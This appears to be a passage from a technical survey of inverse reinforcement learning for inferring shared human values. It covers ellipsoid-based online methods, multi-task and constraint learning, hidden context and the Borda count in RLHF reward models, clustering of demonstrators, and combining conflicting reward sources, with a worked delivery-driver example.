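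The gap between d and d² comes from the ellipsoids. With ten weights, a cut is only guaranteed to shrink the volume by about 4 per cent, because the new ellipsoid extends beyond the half that is left. *Online Inverse Linear Optimization* (2025) describes a later method, by Gollapudi and others, that keeps a slightly enlarged copy of the remaining region and uses its centre of mass as the guess. Each serious mistake then removes a fixed fraction of the volume however many weights there are, so the number of such mistakes grows in proportion to d, as in the adversary's lower bound.

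Gollapudi's method belongs to a line of work in which the agent sees the person's own choice after every task, and the usual measure is the total loss over all tasks. *Tight Regret Bound for Online Inverse Linear Optimization via Multiscale Matrix Weights* (2026) reports that a recent algorithm keeps this total proportional to d, no matter how many tasks follow. Even an agent that starts out knowing nothing about a person's values can therefore work for them indefinitely with limited total loss.

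The weak point is the assumption that the person chooses well. The argument for the cut holds as long as the person's choice is no worse than the agent's, even if it is imperfect. If it is worse, the cut can remove the true values, as *Minimax-Optimal Small-Loss Regret in Online Convex Optimization and Applications to Contextual Search* (2026) points out. *Finite and Corruption-Robust Regret Bounds in Online Inverse Linear Optimization* (Oki and Sakaue, 2026) offers a partial remedy for one broad class of structured choice problems, an algorithm that detects contradictions in the feedback. If C of the person's choices are corrupted, the algorithm's guaranteed limit on total loss is C + 1 times as large as without corruption.

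### Acting well without knowing the reward

The agent may never find the shared reward, even though the number of surprises is limited. Suppose the driver's firm delivers only groceries from now on. An agent that starts with the range from 7.5 to 12.5 will take the long route every time, and the driver will agree. The agent will learn nothing more about the weight, but it will make no mistakes. If the firm then takes on a parcel for which a minute is worth 4.4, the agent may get the route wrong, but the correction will narrow the range. An agent can make a mistake only when a task depends on something it doesn't know, and that is also when a demonstration is informative.

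Amin and colleagues prove a partial converse. If the agent has reached a point where no possible task could surprise it again, its guess for each weight must be within ε of the true value. But the agent can't ensure that it reaches this point when someone else picks the tasks. It also can't tell whether a long run without surprises means it has reached this point or only that the tasks were easy.

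The human has to judge every proposal, but Amin and colleagues consider this burden reasonable because the human only has to say whether the proposal is good enough. They also suggest that a bad policy arguably shouldn't count as a mistake if the human doesn't recognise it as bad. That standard seems too generous for a value like pedestrian safety, because a driver could easily overlook a small extra risk on a route and still object to it once someone pointed it out.

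A person also can't realistically demonstrate a complete policy, so another version of the algorithm uses single trips. The human steps in when the agent takes a clearly inferior action and demonstrates from the state where it went wrong, since a new trip from the start might never reach that state. What happens on one trip depends partly on chance, so the agent combines a batch of trips before each cut. Batching multiplies the bound by roughly 1/ε², or about 100 if the tolerance ε is 0.1.

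### Common sense for a robot arm

The ellipsoid algorithm needs a list of features. *Multi Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Common Sense Reward* (Glazer, Navon and colleagues, 2024) uses the additive model but represents the shared reward with a neural network, so nobody has to break that reward down into features. The paper calls it the common-sense reward. A household robot's task reward might be for taking out the rubbish, while its common-sense reward would cover things like handling delicate objects with care, saving electricity and closing cupboard doors.

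Their method is based on adversarial IRL, which trains two programs against each other. One is an agent that tries to behave like the expert. The other is a *discriminator*, which looks at a move and estimates the probability that it came from the expert rather than the agent. Glazer and colleagues build the discriminator for task t from three parts:

D = exp(f + R_t) ÷ (exp(f + R_t) + π_t)

R_t is the known task reward, π_t is the probability with which the agent for that task makes the move, and f is the learned common-sense reward. Each task has its own agent, but all the discriminators use the same f. Training alternates between the agents, which train on R_t + f, and the discriminators, which learn to tell the agents apart from the experts. Because R_t is already in the formula, f only has to account for the expert behavior that the task's goal doesn't explain, but it has to do this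 for all the tasks at once.

Glazer and colleagues tested this on Meta-World, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm, such as closing a drawer or pressing a button. They invented two common-sense rewards. One penalises the gripper for moving faster or slower than a target speed, and the other penalises the arm when the overall size of its control signals is above or below a target. The experts were programs they trained on the task reward plus one of these two rewards.

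With a single task and a single target position, the method seemed to work at first, and the agent picked up the expert's speed during training. But when Glazer and colleagues used the final learned reward to train a new agent from scratch on the same task and target, the new agent did not learn that speed. The correlation between the learned reward and the true one was only 0.18. The reward had changed along with the first agent throughout training, and its final version had never before been used to train an agent from scratch.

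They then trained on five targets of one task, such as five drawer positions, and finally on six tasks with five targets each. The table shows how close new agents came to the target speed or signal size, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Source of the common-sense reward and where the new agent used it | Gripper speed | Signal size |
|---|---|---|
| Five targets of one task; new targets of that task | 0.82 to 0.93 | 0.90 to 0.92 |
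| Five targets of one task; a different task | 0.20 to 0.50 | 0.43 to 0.63 |
| Six tasks; a task not among them | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| No common-sense reward; the same unseen task | 0.40 | 0.52 |

A reward learned from several targets of one task was useful for that task but close to useless on others, even though neither of the true rewards depended on the task. On a different task, the new agents did about as well as the agent in the last row, which had no common-sense reward. With six tasks, the learned reward transferred to the unseen one, and its correlation with the true reward rose to 0.88 for speed and 0.81 for signal size. The new agents still completed the unseen task at least 98.9 per cent of the time.

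More data can't explain the improvement from one target to five, since the single-target experiment used 60,000 demonstrations and the five-target experiment used 50,000. It could explain part of the improvement from one task to six, because the six-task experiment used 10,000 demonstrations for each target of each task, or about 300,000 in total.

The experiments are also easier than the delivery problem. The arm could complete its task and keep to the target speed, so the experts never had to give up some of one to get more of the other. The results are good evidence that a variety of tasks helps a learner identify the shared value. They are much weaker evidence that it can learn how much that value weighs against a task's goal, which is what the driver's trips reveal.

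### Shared rules

Some shared values work more like rules than weights. For example, a friend should not break your plates, whether they are making toast or washing up in your kitchen. *Inverse constraint learning* infers such rules from demonstrations. *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (2018) posed the problem of finding a constraint that holds across several tasks, and *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (Kim, Swamy and colleagues, 2023) developed a version that works with neural networks.

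Kim and colleagues again assume that the learner knows each task's reward. For each task, the learner trains an agent to maximise that reward, then compares the agent with the expert. If the agent earns more by going somewhere the expert never goes, that place is probably forbidden. The learner therefore looks for the constraint that penalises the agents most among those the experts never break in any task. It then retrains the agents under this constraint and repeats the comparison.

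With one task, this method tends to forbid too much. The expert takes one path, so the constraint that best separates the expert from the agent forbids the rest of the environment. Kim and colleagues demonstrated this in a simulated maze with ten tasks, each with its own combination of start and goal. The robot could pass through the walls but was penalized for every step inside one. From one task, the learner inferred nonexistent walls that would have blocked more than half of the ten tasks. Learning ten constraints separately and then combining them also failed. When the learner trained one constraint on all ten tasks, it recovered the maze approximately, and its agents matched the experts in performance and safety.

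Under Kim and colleagues' theorem, to be certain of the exact constraint, the learner needs demonstrations from as many different expert policies as there are pairs of states and actions, and the constraint must have stopped the expert from getting more reward in each one. For 1,000 junctions with 3 turns at each, that means 3,000 policies. As with the limit on surprises, acting well takes much less. If new tasks are drawn at random from the same source as the old ones, the number of tasks needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidate constraints. This guarantee covers average performance, so the agent may still be unsafe in an occasional new task.

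A learned constraint may also depend on more than the person's values. In *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025) consider driving through a forest without hitting the trees. A careful driver avoids the trees and also every combination of position and speed from which a crash is inevitable. Qadri and colleagues prove that even ideal demonstrations can't distinguish the rule "don't hit trees" from this larger set of forbidden states, and that the learner ends up with the larger set. That set depends on the car. Better brakes would make some of the forbidden states safe, and worse brakes would make some of the permitted states deadly. The learned constraint therefore doesn't carry over to other cars, although the rule about trees does.

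Strict rules model the delivery driver poorly. The driver took the short route with the medicine, so any rule the driver never breaks must permit that route. An agent that followed only such rules would take the short route with groceries too, because it saves 10 minutes and no rule forbids it. Glazer and colleagues make a similar point about energy, which we may want a robot to save without banning its use.

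### Task rewards that are wrong or missing

All of these methods except one for hard constraints, described below, depend on someone supplying the task reward. People find it easier to write a reward for one environment at a time than one that works in many. Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, asked participants to write a separate reward for each environment. A program then treated these rewards as evidence about one true reward, assuming that the behaviour each of them produces should score well under it. Compared with writing a single reward for all the environments, this took 51.4 per cent less time on average and led to 69.8 per cent less regret in new environments. The advantage was clearest when each environment contained some but not all of the relevant features. The participants could see the behaviour they were meant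 to produce, so the study doesn't show how well people would do if they also had to decide what they wanted.

If the task rewards are unknown, the learner can't use the additive model to separate them from the shared reward. Suppose it doesn't know what a minute is worth for any of the driver's parcels. The weight on risk could be 1, with a minute worth more than 0.4 for the medicine and less than 0.4 for the other two. It could just as well be 100, with a threshold of 40 instead of 0.4. In general, the learner can add anything to the shared reward and subtract the same amount from every task reward without changing the totals.

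Glazer and colleagues compared their method with one that tried to learn the whole reward for each task, without separating shared values from task goals. Although the comparison method received demonstrations of the test task, which their own method did not, it completed that task only about two thirds of the time. Recent work on constraints mostly still assumes that the learner knows the task reward. Examples include *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) and Papadopoulos and Vouros's *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (2026).

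Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*, identify safe policies without knowing the goal of each task. They assume that the person keeps certain totals, such as total risk, below fixed limits in every task. If two policies stay within the limits, so does any mixture of them, because its totals lie between theirs. The learner can therefore treat every mixture of the demonstrated policies as safe. Lindner and colleagues prove that this is the largest set of policies that can be guaranteed safe from the demonstrations. Kim and colleagues object that an agent confined to mixtures of old behaviour may do very badly at a new task. This loss in performance disappears with enough varied and nearly optimal demonstrations, provided that the new tasks resemble the old ones.

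A wrong task reward can be worse than a missing one, because the learner treats it as correct. Some errors do no harm. If the firm overstates the worth of every minute by a factor of two, the range for w becomes 15 to 25, but an agent that uses the same figures for new parcels will still choose the same routes. An error about one parcel is more serious. If the learner uses a worth of 6 per minute for the repair part, it will conclude that w is at least 15, while the medicine trip still limits w to 12.5. No weight then fits both trips, even though the driver has been consistent.

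The proof that the ellipsoid algorithm never removes the true reward requires the agent and the human to use the same task reward R, so that R cancels. If the error in R is below ε/2 in every weight, it can't make a cut remove the true reward, but a larger error can.

Other errors produce no contradiction. Suppose the crate with the repair part was too tall for a bridge on the short route, and nobody told the learner. The driver had no choice on that trip, so it isn't evidence of how the driver weighs risk. The other two trips only place w between 2.5 and 12.5, and it could easily be 5. The learner would still report a range of 7.5 to 12.5, which is consistent with every recorded trip.

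## When demonstrations contradict each other

Suppose the driver's log contains one more trip, on which the van took the short route with groceries. If the driver chose well, this trip implies that a unit of risk counts for at most 2.5, but the repair trip implies that it counts for at least 7.5. No weight fits both trips. The firm has also checked how much a minute is worth for every parcel, so different task goals can't explain the conflict.

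Several things could have happened. The driver may have missed a turn. The streets may have been empty because of a public holiday, which the driver could see but the log doesn't record. Someone else may have been driving. The trip may date from before a near miss that made the driver more careful. Or two of the driver's norms may have clashed that afternoon, such as keeping away from pedestrians and returning to the depot by five. The right response depends on the cause. If there were two drivers, for example, someone has to decide whose values an agent should follow.

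### One reward for two kinds of chooser

A learner that fits a single reward to contradictory choices still produces a result, but that result can rank the options wrongly. Suppose 70 per cent of a group prefer option x to option y by 1, and the other 30 per cent prefer y by 8. Everyone follows the exponential choice model with σ at 1. Members of the majority pick x 73.1 per cent of the time and members of the minority almost never do, so x gets 51.2 per cent of all choices. The value gap that best fits this share is ln(0.512 ÷ 0.488), or about +0.05, so the learner ranks x very slightly above y. But the average gap across the group is 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 8 = −1.7, which clearly favours y.

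More data won't help, because +0.05 is the best fit even to unlimited choices. The strength of the minority's preference also makes almost no difference to the fit. If they preferred y by 80 instead of 8, the average gap would fall to −23.3, but the fitted gap would still be about +0.05, because people who already pick y nearly every time can't pick it much more often. The single fit combines people's preferences in a way nobody chose, which is a problem whether or not the average is the right way to combine them.

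A similar effect occurs in the delivery log. Suppose two drivers share the van equally, and each always takes the route they consider better. One gives risk a weight of 10 and the other a weight of 1. The first takes the short route only with medicine, and the second takes it with everything. If a learner assumes a single driver with σ = 10, the weight that best fits the combined trips is about 4.7. An agent with this weight would take the short route with repair parts, unlike the first driver, and the long route with groceries, unlike the second.

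Koev's (2026) master's thesis on learning to drive from a mixture of styles, *Social Impact Regularization in IQ-Learn*, describes two other ways a single fit can fail. If conflicting styles are equally common, the learned reward can settle on one of them arbitrarily or swing between them. If a few hostile drivers contaminate a mostly safe record, the reward reflects some of their intent, and the resulting car crashes more often than a safe driver would. As a remedy, Koev has the designer specify how much weight the car should give to its effects on neighbouring vehicles, then pushes the learned reward towards that target. This makes the choice explicit, but the designer has to justify the target on grounds other than the demonstrations.

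### Hidden context and the Borda count

Chatbot developers face the same problem on a large scale. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people compare pairs of replies, and a *reward model* learns from their comparisons to give each reply a score. The developers then train the chatbot to produce replies that score highly. The usual reward model applies the exponential choice model to two options and treats all comparisons as if one person had made them.

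Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term *hidden context* for anything that affects people's comparisons but is missing from the reward model's input. It covers who is judging, which instructions they are following, what they know that the learner doesn't, and random lapses. Their main theorem describes how a single score combines all of this. If the learner has unlimited comparisons of pairs picked at random and can give each option any score, it ranks the options by their *Borda count*:

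BC(a) = average, over all options b, of the probability that people prefer a to b

The name comes from a voting rule that gives a candidate a point for every rival ranked below them on a ballot. The rule doesn't measure how much the voter prefers the candidate to each rival, which is why the minority's strong preference for y had so little effect on the fitted gap.

In one example from the paper, there are three options whose values depend on the hidden context:

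| Option | Value in 60% of cases | Value in 30% | Value in 10% | Average value | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 10 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 0.57 |
| b | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2.8 | 0.60 |
| c | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0.33 |

Option a has the highest average value and beats each of the others in 60 per cent of comparisons. Yet the learner ranks b first, because b beats c 90 per cent of the time. Without c in the data, a would come first. The ranking of two replies can therefore depend on which other replies the developers included.

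Some hidden context is harmless. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, the learned ranking matches the ranking by average value if the hidden context adds the same kind of independent random noise to the value of every option. Ordinary carelessness may be close to this kind of noise. Differences between people usually aren't, because they affect some options much more than others. In the paper's example, a chatbot advises students on applying to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would slightly prefer not to read about grants for poor students, while a few badly need the information, and the reward model learns to leave it out.

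A better way of fitting the scores can't fully solve the problem. Suppose option a is always worth 0, while b is worth 3 to half the people and −1 to the other half. The average value of b is 1, so b is better than a on average. If b is instead worth 1 to the first half and −3 to the second, its average is −1, so a is better. Exactly half the people prefer b in both cases, so an algorithm that uses only the comparisons can't distinguish the cases and will rank the options wrongly in at least one of them.

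The link to voting also means people may have a reason to lie. Under the Borda count, someone who wants option a to win can help it by ranking its strongest rival low, even if that rival is their second choice.

### Finding the conflict in chatbot data

Siththaranjan and colleagues also propose a way to detect hidden context. Their reward model gives each reply a distribution of scores instead of a single score. In one version, each distribution is a bell curve with its own mean and width, and the learner adjusts the curves so that a random draw from the chosen reply's curve is likely to exceed one from the rejected reply's. A wide curve suggests that people judged the reply inconsistently. For a whole dataset, the learner calculates r², the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between replies. The remaining share is its estimate of the effect of hidden context.

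They tested this on a public dataset in which some people had judged which of two replies was more helpful and others which was less harmful. The dataset had little hidden context at first, because the prompts often revealed the criterion. Most prompts in the harmlessness half were attempts to provoke harmful replies. To hide the criterion, they had a language model, GPT-3.5, relabel a random half of the data by the opposite one. Then they tested each reward model on *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help, by checking whether it scored the harmful reply higher than a safe one.

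| Reward model | Labels in training | Prefers the harmful reply to a jailbreak | Agrees with people on which reply is more helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single score | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Single score | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Single score | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Distribution over ten scores, average | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Distribution over ten scores, first percentile | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

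In the last row, the reward model rates each reply by a score near the bottom of its distribution instead of the average. A harmful reply to a jailbreak is often helpful, so its scores vary widely and the lowest are very low. This cautious scoring more than halved the preference for harmful replies. The reduction was smaller in the bell-curve version, from 30.5 to 20.3 per cent, and agreement on helpfulness fell by 2 percentage points. The experiment tested only the reward models' scores for existing replies and didn't use them to train a chatbot.

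The r² measure fell as expected when the two kinds of labels were mixed. In the bell-curve version, it was 0.89 for helpfulness alone, 0.77 for harmlessness alone, and 0.53 for both. But in the ten-score version, it was 0.53 for harmlessness alone. A low r² is therefore informative only when compared with the r² of a similar model trained on more uniform data. Siththaranjan and colleagues leave open when the learned distributions are accurate. The distributions can't always be accurate, because very different sets of values can produce the same comparisons.

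### Sorting demonstrations by intention

If a record mixes several people or several aims, the learner can try to sort the demonstrations into groups and fit a reward to each. Arora, Banerjee and Doshi (2020), in *Maximum Entropy Multi-Task Inverse RL*, credit Babeş-Vroman and others (2011) with the first method for doing this when nobody has labelled the demonstrations. It alternates between two steps:

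1. Given a provisional reward for each group, the learner estimates the probability that each demonstration belongs to each group.
2. Given those probabilities, it refits each group's reward, so that a demonstration counts most in the group it probably belongs to.

The designer must choose the number of groups beforehand. Choi and Kim (2012) avoided this with a *Dirichlet process*, a prior under which a demonstration tends to join a large existing group but can always start a new one. Some such pressure towards few groups is essential, because a learner that puts each demonstration in its own group avoids all contradictions but learns nothing about what the demonstrations have in common.

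Arora and colleagues grouped the demonstrations and fitted a reward to each group in a single optimisation problem. Each group's reward must reproduce the average feature totals of its demonstrations. Among the rewards and groupings that do so, the learner searches for the most varied behaviour within each group and the simplest division into groups, both measured by entropy.

They based their test on a vegetable-processing shed, where they had seen workers sort onions in two ways. Some picked up and inspected each onion. Others rolled the onions around on the belt and removed any that looked bad, which was faster but less accurate. A simulated robot arm demonstrated both methods, using the same eight features with different weights. The table shows how many onions the arm removed from a belt with 12 blemished and 12 good ones.

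| Source of the behaviour | Inspecting: blemished onions removed | Inspecting: good onions removed | Rolling: blemished onions removed | Rolling: good onions removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrator | 4 | 0 | 8 | 4 |
| Single optimisation problem | 3 | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| Dirichlet process (Choi and Kim) | 2 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Two alternating steps (Babeş-Vroman and others) | 3 | 1 | 5 | 4 |

The new method came closest to the demonstrator overall, and 64 demonstrations were enough for a very small error. But the inspecting robot sometimes got stuck picking up and putting down the same onion, because the learner gave too little weight to the feature meant to prevent this. In a few runs, the method also found only one group where there were two, which is worrying in such a clean test, where two fixed rewards produced all the data.

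Sorting the trips by driver also leaves less evidence about each driver. In the shared delivery log, the short grocery trips clearly belong to the careless driver, whose weight is 1, and the long trips belong to the careful driver, whose weight is 10. The medicine trips fit both. If the learner assigned them all to the careless driver, it would lose its only upper limit on the careful driver's weight. These three methods also treat each group as a separate problem, so they can't use one driver's trips to help estimate a value that both drivers share.

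### Teachers who nearly agree

When people differ only slightly, it may be better to treat the differences as noise. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning From Like-Minded Teachers*, Noothigattu, Yan and Procaccia (2021) assume that every teacher's weights are a random variation on one shared set, and that each teacher acts perfectly on their own version. They take the idea from the philosopher John Rawls, who compared moral judgement to grammar. Competent speakers know the same rules but still make mistakes when tired or distracted, and on this view people likewise apply a common morality imperfectly.

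A learner can pool all the demonstrations and find a policy with the same average feature totals, as Abbeel and Ng's apprenticeship learning does. With enough teachers and long enough demonstrations, the resulting policy does almost as well by the underlying weights as copying a randomly chosen teacher. Noothigattu and colleagues prove a limit on how far this policy falls short of the best one, but the limit grows in proportion to the number of features.

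Teachers' errors don't always cancel out, even with many teachers, because the noise affects their weights and the learner sees only their choices. One of the paper's test problems can be read as a choice of route. A compromise route scores 1 for speed and 1 for safety, a fast one scores 2 and −0.5, and a safe one scores −0.5 and 2. If the underlying weights are both 1, the compromise is worth 2 and the other two are worth 1.5 each. But if the teachers' weights vary around 1 with a standard deviation of 1, only about 22 per cent of them will take the compromise. The rest will split evenly between the two extremes, so a learner that followed the most popular choice would always take one of the worse routes.

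In this case, the learner can do better by using the share of teachers who chose each action. Noothigattu and colleagues look for the underlying weights that would produce those shares. They tested the method on problems of this type with 500 simulated teachers, varying how attractive the extreme options were. In some settings, the method found the best action every time even though that action was well short of being the most popular. It failed when so few teachers chose the best action that small errors in the observed shares mattered.

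After finding weights that fit, the method can also check its answer by searching for other weights that fit equally well but make a different action best. If any exist, the teachers' choices don't determine the best action. Noothigattu and colleagues prove that this can happen even with an unlimited number of teachers. In their example, a third of the teachers choose each of three actions, and two sets of underlying weights with different best actions both predict exactly that split. In such a problem, no algorithm can be sure of doing better than copying a random teacher.

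The method for finding the best action covers only one-off choices, with noise that follows the same bell curve in every weight. A more basic problem is the assumption that the weights share a common centre. A learner could calculate a weight between the two drivers' weights of 10 and 1, but nothing in their trips suggests that either driver is trying and failing to follow it.

### Norms that clash

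One person with stable values can also look inconsistent if the learner describes those values too crudely. The driver may try never to pass a school when classes end and always to deliver medicine within the hour. On most days the driver can follow both rules, but when they conflict, one has to be broken. If the learner represents trips only by minutes and units of risk, a medicine trip by the long route then contradicts the earlier one.

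In *Inverse Norm Conflict Resolution*, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2018) write norms in *linear temporal logic*, a formal language for statements with words like "always", "eventually" and "until". An ordinary reward depends only on the current state and action, so it can't express a norm about the order of events unless the state includes a record of them. They measure how badly a norm is broken by the smallest number of time steps that must be ignored for it to hold, with later steps counting for less. Each norm has a weight, and the person minimises the weighted total of these violations. The learner starts with a list of possible norms and adjusts their weights until the predicted behaviour is as close as possible to the demonstrations.

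They tried this on a grid of nine squares. The agent starts in the bottom-left corner and wants to spend its time in the top-left corner, but it should avoid the square between them. Its moves go astray 20 per cent of the time. The best plan depends on the relative weights of the two norms, and may be to go straight through the bad square, pass through the centre, go all the way round the right-hand side, or give up on the good square. The learner's list also included two false norms, to avoid the good square and to seek out the bad one.

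In the first three cases, the learner gave the false norms almost no weight and reproduced the demonstrator's plan exactly. In the last, it correctly gave the most weight to avoiding the bad square but chose the wrong action in some squares. The learned weights were less accurate than the plans. When the true weights were equal, the learner gave 0.668 to reaching the good square and 0.332 to avoiding the bad one. Both pairs of weights lead to the same plan, because the agent goes straight through unless avoiding the bad square counts at least 1.82 times as much as reaching the good one. Only more varied demonstrations could narrow the weights further.

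The main practical obstacle is computing time, which grows exponentially with the number of norms. Kasenberg and Scheutz say this makes the algorithm impractical for real systems. Counting time steps is also a poor measure of how serious some violations are, because driving past the school for ten seconds could be much worse than being ten minutes late.

### Keeping both answers open

Sometimes two sources of evidence about the same person conflict. *Combining reward information from multiple sources* (Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof, 2021) describes Alice, who says she wants avocado toast but almost always eats cake. She may have said this to impress her friends, or she may want to eat better but give in to temptation. A learner that relies on what she says and one that relies on what she does will confidently reach opposite conclusions about which food she prefers.

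The standard Bayesian approach is to multiply the probabilities from the two sources. That works if the learner has the right model of each source, but can go badly wrong otherwise. Suppose the delivery driver says in an interview that a unit of risk counts for 20, while a weight of 10 best fits the trips, and the learner takes each figure to be accurate to within a standard deviation of 1. Multiplying gives a bell curve centred on 15 with a standard deviation of only 0.7. The learner is now more confident than it would be from either source alone, even though its new estimate is five of the original standard deviations from both figures.

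Krasheninnikov and colleagues argue that the learner should become less certain instead. They propose four properties for the broader distribution over rewards:

- It should allow for each source being right about some features and wrong about others, so it should include every reward that takes each feature's weight from one source or the other.
- It should include the trade-offs in between. For the driver, these are the weights between 10 and 20.
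- Where both sources lead to the same behaviour, most rewards in the distribution should lead to it too. Weights of 10 and 20 both favour the long route with groceries, so there is no reason for doubt about that trip.
- Where the sources lead to different behaviour, each behaviour should have about the same probability.

The last property differs from treating all the weights between the sources as equally likely. With medicine, the driver should take the short route if the weight is below 12.5. If every weight from 10 to 20 were equally likely, the short route would have only a 25 per cent chance of being right, although one of the two sources supports it.

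Their method, *Multitask Inverse Reward Design* (MIRD), therefore mixes behaviour instead of weights. To draw one reward from the distribution, it simulates a random proportion of trajectories from an agent following the first reward and the rest from an agent following the second, then uses IRL to fit a single reward to the mixture. Repeating this with different proportions gives the whole distribution. Each draw has the same flaw as any single reward fitted to contradictory demonstrations, but the learner doesn't rely on any one draw.

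Every reward that MIRD produces leads to average feature totals between those of the two original rewards. Whatever the true reward is, an agent that optimises one of MIRD's rewards under the same model of noisy choice therefore does no worse on average than an agent that optimises the worse of the two originals. This guarantee is weak if both sources are bad.

MIRD has the third and fourth properties but lacks the first two. A variant, MIRD-IF, starts from every combination of the two sources' feature weights. It has all four properties, but the third only in a weak form that applies when all the combinations lead to the same behaviour. The number of combinations doubles with every feature on which the sources disagree, so ten such features give 1,024 combinations.

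MIRD and MIRD-IF led to different behaviour in a simulated kitchen. An agent can turn flour into pasta or dough, and dough into cake or toast, and none of these steps can be undone. One source gives cake a reward of 3 and the other gives toast a reward of 3, while both give pasta a reward of 1. The agent uses a planning rule that avoids closing off anything it might later turn out to want. With MIRD, it made dough, because neither source would lead to pasta. With MIRD-IF, it left the flour alone, in case both sources were wrong about their highest-reward dish and pasta was best. Each behaviour satisfies one of the desired properties and violates another.

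In a second test, both sources favoured cake and the agent had to bake one. Six of the seven methods succeeded. The seventh put a bell curve around the average of the two rewards, which left a probability of about 22 per cent that the person disliked cake, so the agent wouldn't bake. In a third test, one source rewarded toast and the other gave cake a smaller reward. MIRD and MIRD-IF were the best at keeping the larger reward from determining what the agent did, although they sometimes led it to do nothing. Krasheninnikov and colleagues ran these tests only in this small kitchen with known dynamics, and they didn't test whether the distributions help an agent decide what to ask.

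### Telling the causes apart

A learner can often rule out error as the explanation for a contradiction by looking at several tasks. Under the exponential model, people make more mistakes when the options are close in value. The table shows how often the van would take the short route under four explanations of a contradictory log.

| Explanation | Groceries | Repair part | Medicine | Record that would reveal it |
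|---|---|---|---|---|
| One driver with a weight of 10 who chooses noisily (σ = 10) | 5% | 27% | 73% | The frequencies themselves |
| Two steady drivers with weights of 10 and 1, half the trips each | 50% | 50% | 100% | Who was driving |
| One steady driver whose weight rose from 1 to 10 halfway through | 50% | 50% | 100% | The date |
| One steady driver with a weight of 10, but a tenth of the usual risk on half the days | 50% | 50% | 100% | How busy the streets were |

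Noise can't produce the lower three rows. A minute is worth three times as much with a repair part as with groceries, so a noisy driver would take the short route more often with the repair part. If the log covered only one kind of parcel, the learner couldn't use this test, because some amount of noise could explain any split between the two routes.

The other three explanations give identical frequencies, so the routes alone can't distinguish them. For example, the short route carries the same total penalty for a careful driver on a quiet day (10 × 0.4 = 4) as for a careless driver on a busy day (1 × 4 = 4). An agent that has to deliver groceries through busy streets needs to know which explanation is correct. The long route is right if the driver's values have changed or if the short trips all took place on quiet days, but if there are two drivers, it suits only one of them.

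Recording names, dates and street conditions would show which explanation is right, as long as they vary separately. If a new driver started on the first day of the school holidays, the log would again fit more than one explanation. Names also help with the group that was split over x and y. A learner that can follow each person through repeated choices will soon find that some people pick x about 73 per cent of the time and others almost never do. Measuring how strongly the second group prefers y takes much longer, because at a gap of 8 a person picks x only about once in 3,000 choices. The calculation also works only if everyone's choices are equally noisy.

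Even a complete record of someone's behavior may not distinguish a systematic mistake from a value. If Alice eats cake every evening, a better log of her meals won't show whether she prefers cake or keeps giving in to it.

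## Shared values with weights that differ between tasks or people

If two drivers give risk weights of 10 and 1, their demonstrations will contradict each other in a shared log, but both drivers may still care about saving time and not hurting anyone. A learner can fit a separate reward function for each driver while assuming that all the functions are made of the same terms. What it learns about one driver can then help it learn about the other.

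The same idea applies to one person whose priorities change between tasks. *Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning* (Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf, 2011) treats this case and the case of several people as one problem, because in both the learner has several sets of demonstrations and must find a reward for each.

### Rewards from a common distribution

The simplest assumption is that the rewards resemble one another. Suppose the weights a firm's drivers give to risk follow a bell curve with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2. A new driver's weight is estimated at 16 from their first trips, with a standard deviation of 4 because the trips are so few. Combining this estimate with the bell curve gives 11.2. If the estimate is still 16 after many more trips, but its standard deviation has fallen to 1, the combined estimate rises to 14.8. The other drivers' trips matter most while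 the learner has little data on the new driver.

Usually the learner also has to estimate the distribution. In Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf's first model, the learner starts with a prior over possible distributions. It draws one distribution at random, then draws a reward and a noise level for every task. It repeats this many times and counts a draw more heavily if it makes the demonstrations more probable. Each task's demonstrations therefore affect the learner's estimates for the others.

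Their second model replaces the exponential choice model, which they find hard to justify, with a prior belief about how close to optimal the demonstrator is. For each candidate reward, the learner calculates how far the demonstrator's policy would fall short of the best one, and it gives little credence to candidates that imply a large shortfall.

Both models need a lot of computing. Gleave and Habryka (2018), in *Multi-task Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call the inference intractable even for moderately sized problems and propose a cheaper method. The learner fits a set of weights θᵢ to each task i under the exponential choice model, but it also pays a penalty of

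½λ‖θᵢ − θ̄‖²

where θ̄ is the average of the weights across all tasks and λ sets how strongly the penalty pulls each task towards that average. This is equivalent to assuming that the weights follow a bell curve around θ̄.

The method was tested on a grid of 81 squares that contained dirt, grass, lava, gold and silver. One simulated person liked silver, another liked gold and a third liked both, while all three agreed about the other materials. The learner received 1,000 demonstrations from each of two people and between 1 and 100 from the third. It wasn't told which squares contained the same material, so it had to learn a separate reward for each square.

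After two demonstrations from the third person, the new method found a nearly optimal policy in all five runs. A learner trained only on the third person's demonstrations needed at least 50, even in its best run. Pooling everyone's demonstrations worked well for the person who liked both metals but never earned a positive total for either of the others. The new method also failed for those two people when it had no demonstrations from them, so it must have learned a good deal from the first one or two.

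Gleave and Habryka had less success with simulated robots that move continuously. They represented the reward with a neural network, where a small change in one parameter can greatly alter the output, so pulling parameters towards an average makes little sense. Instead, they trained a starting network that adversarial IRL could quickly adapt to each task. But adversarial IRL did badly on these problems even with one task and plenty of demonstrations, so the multi-task version did badly too. They suspect this is because very different ways of moving can be equally good.

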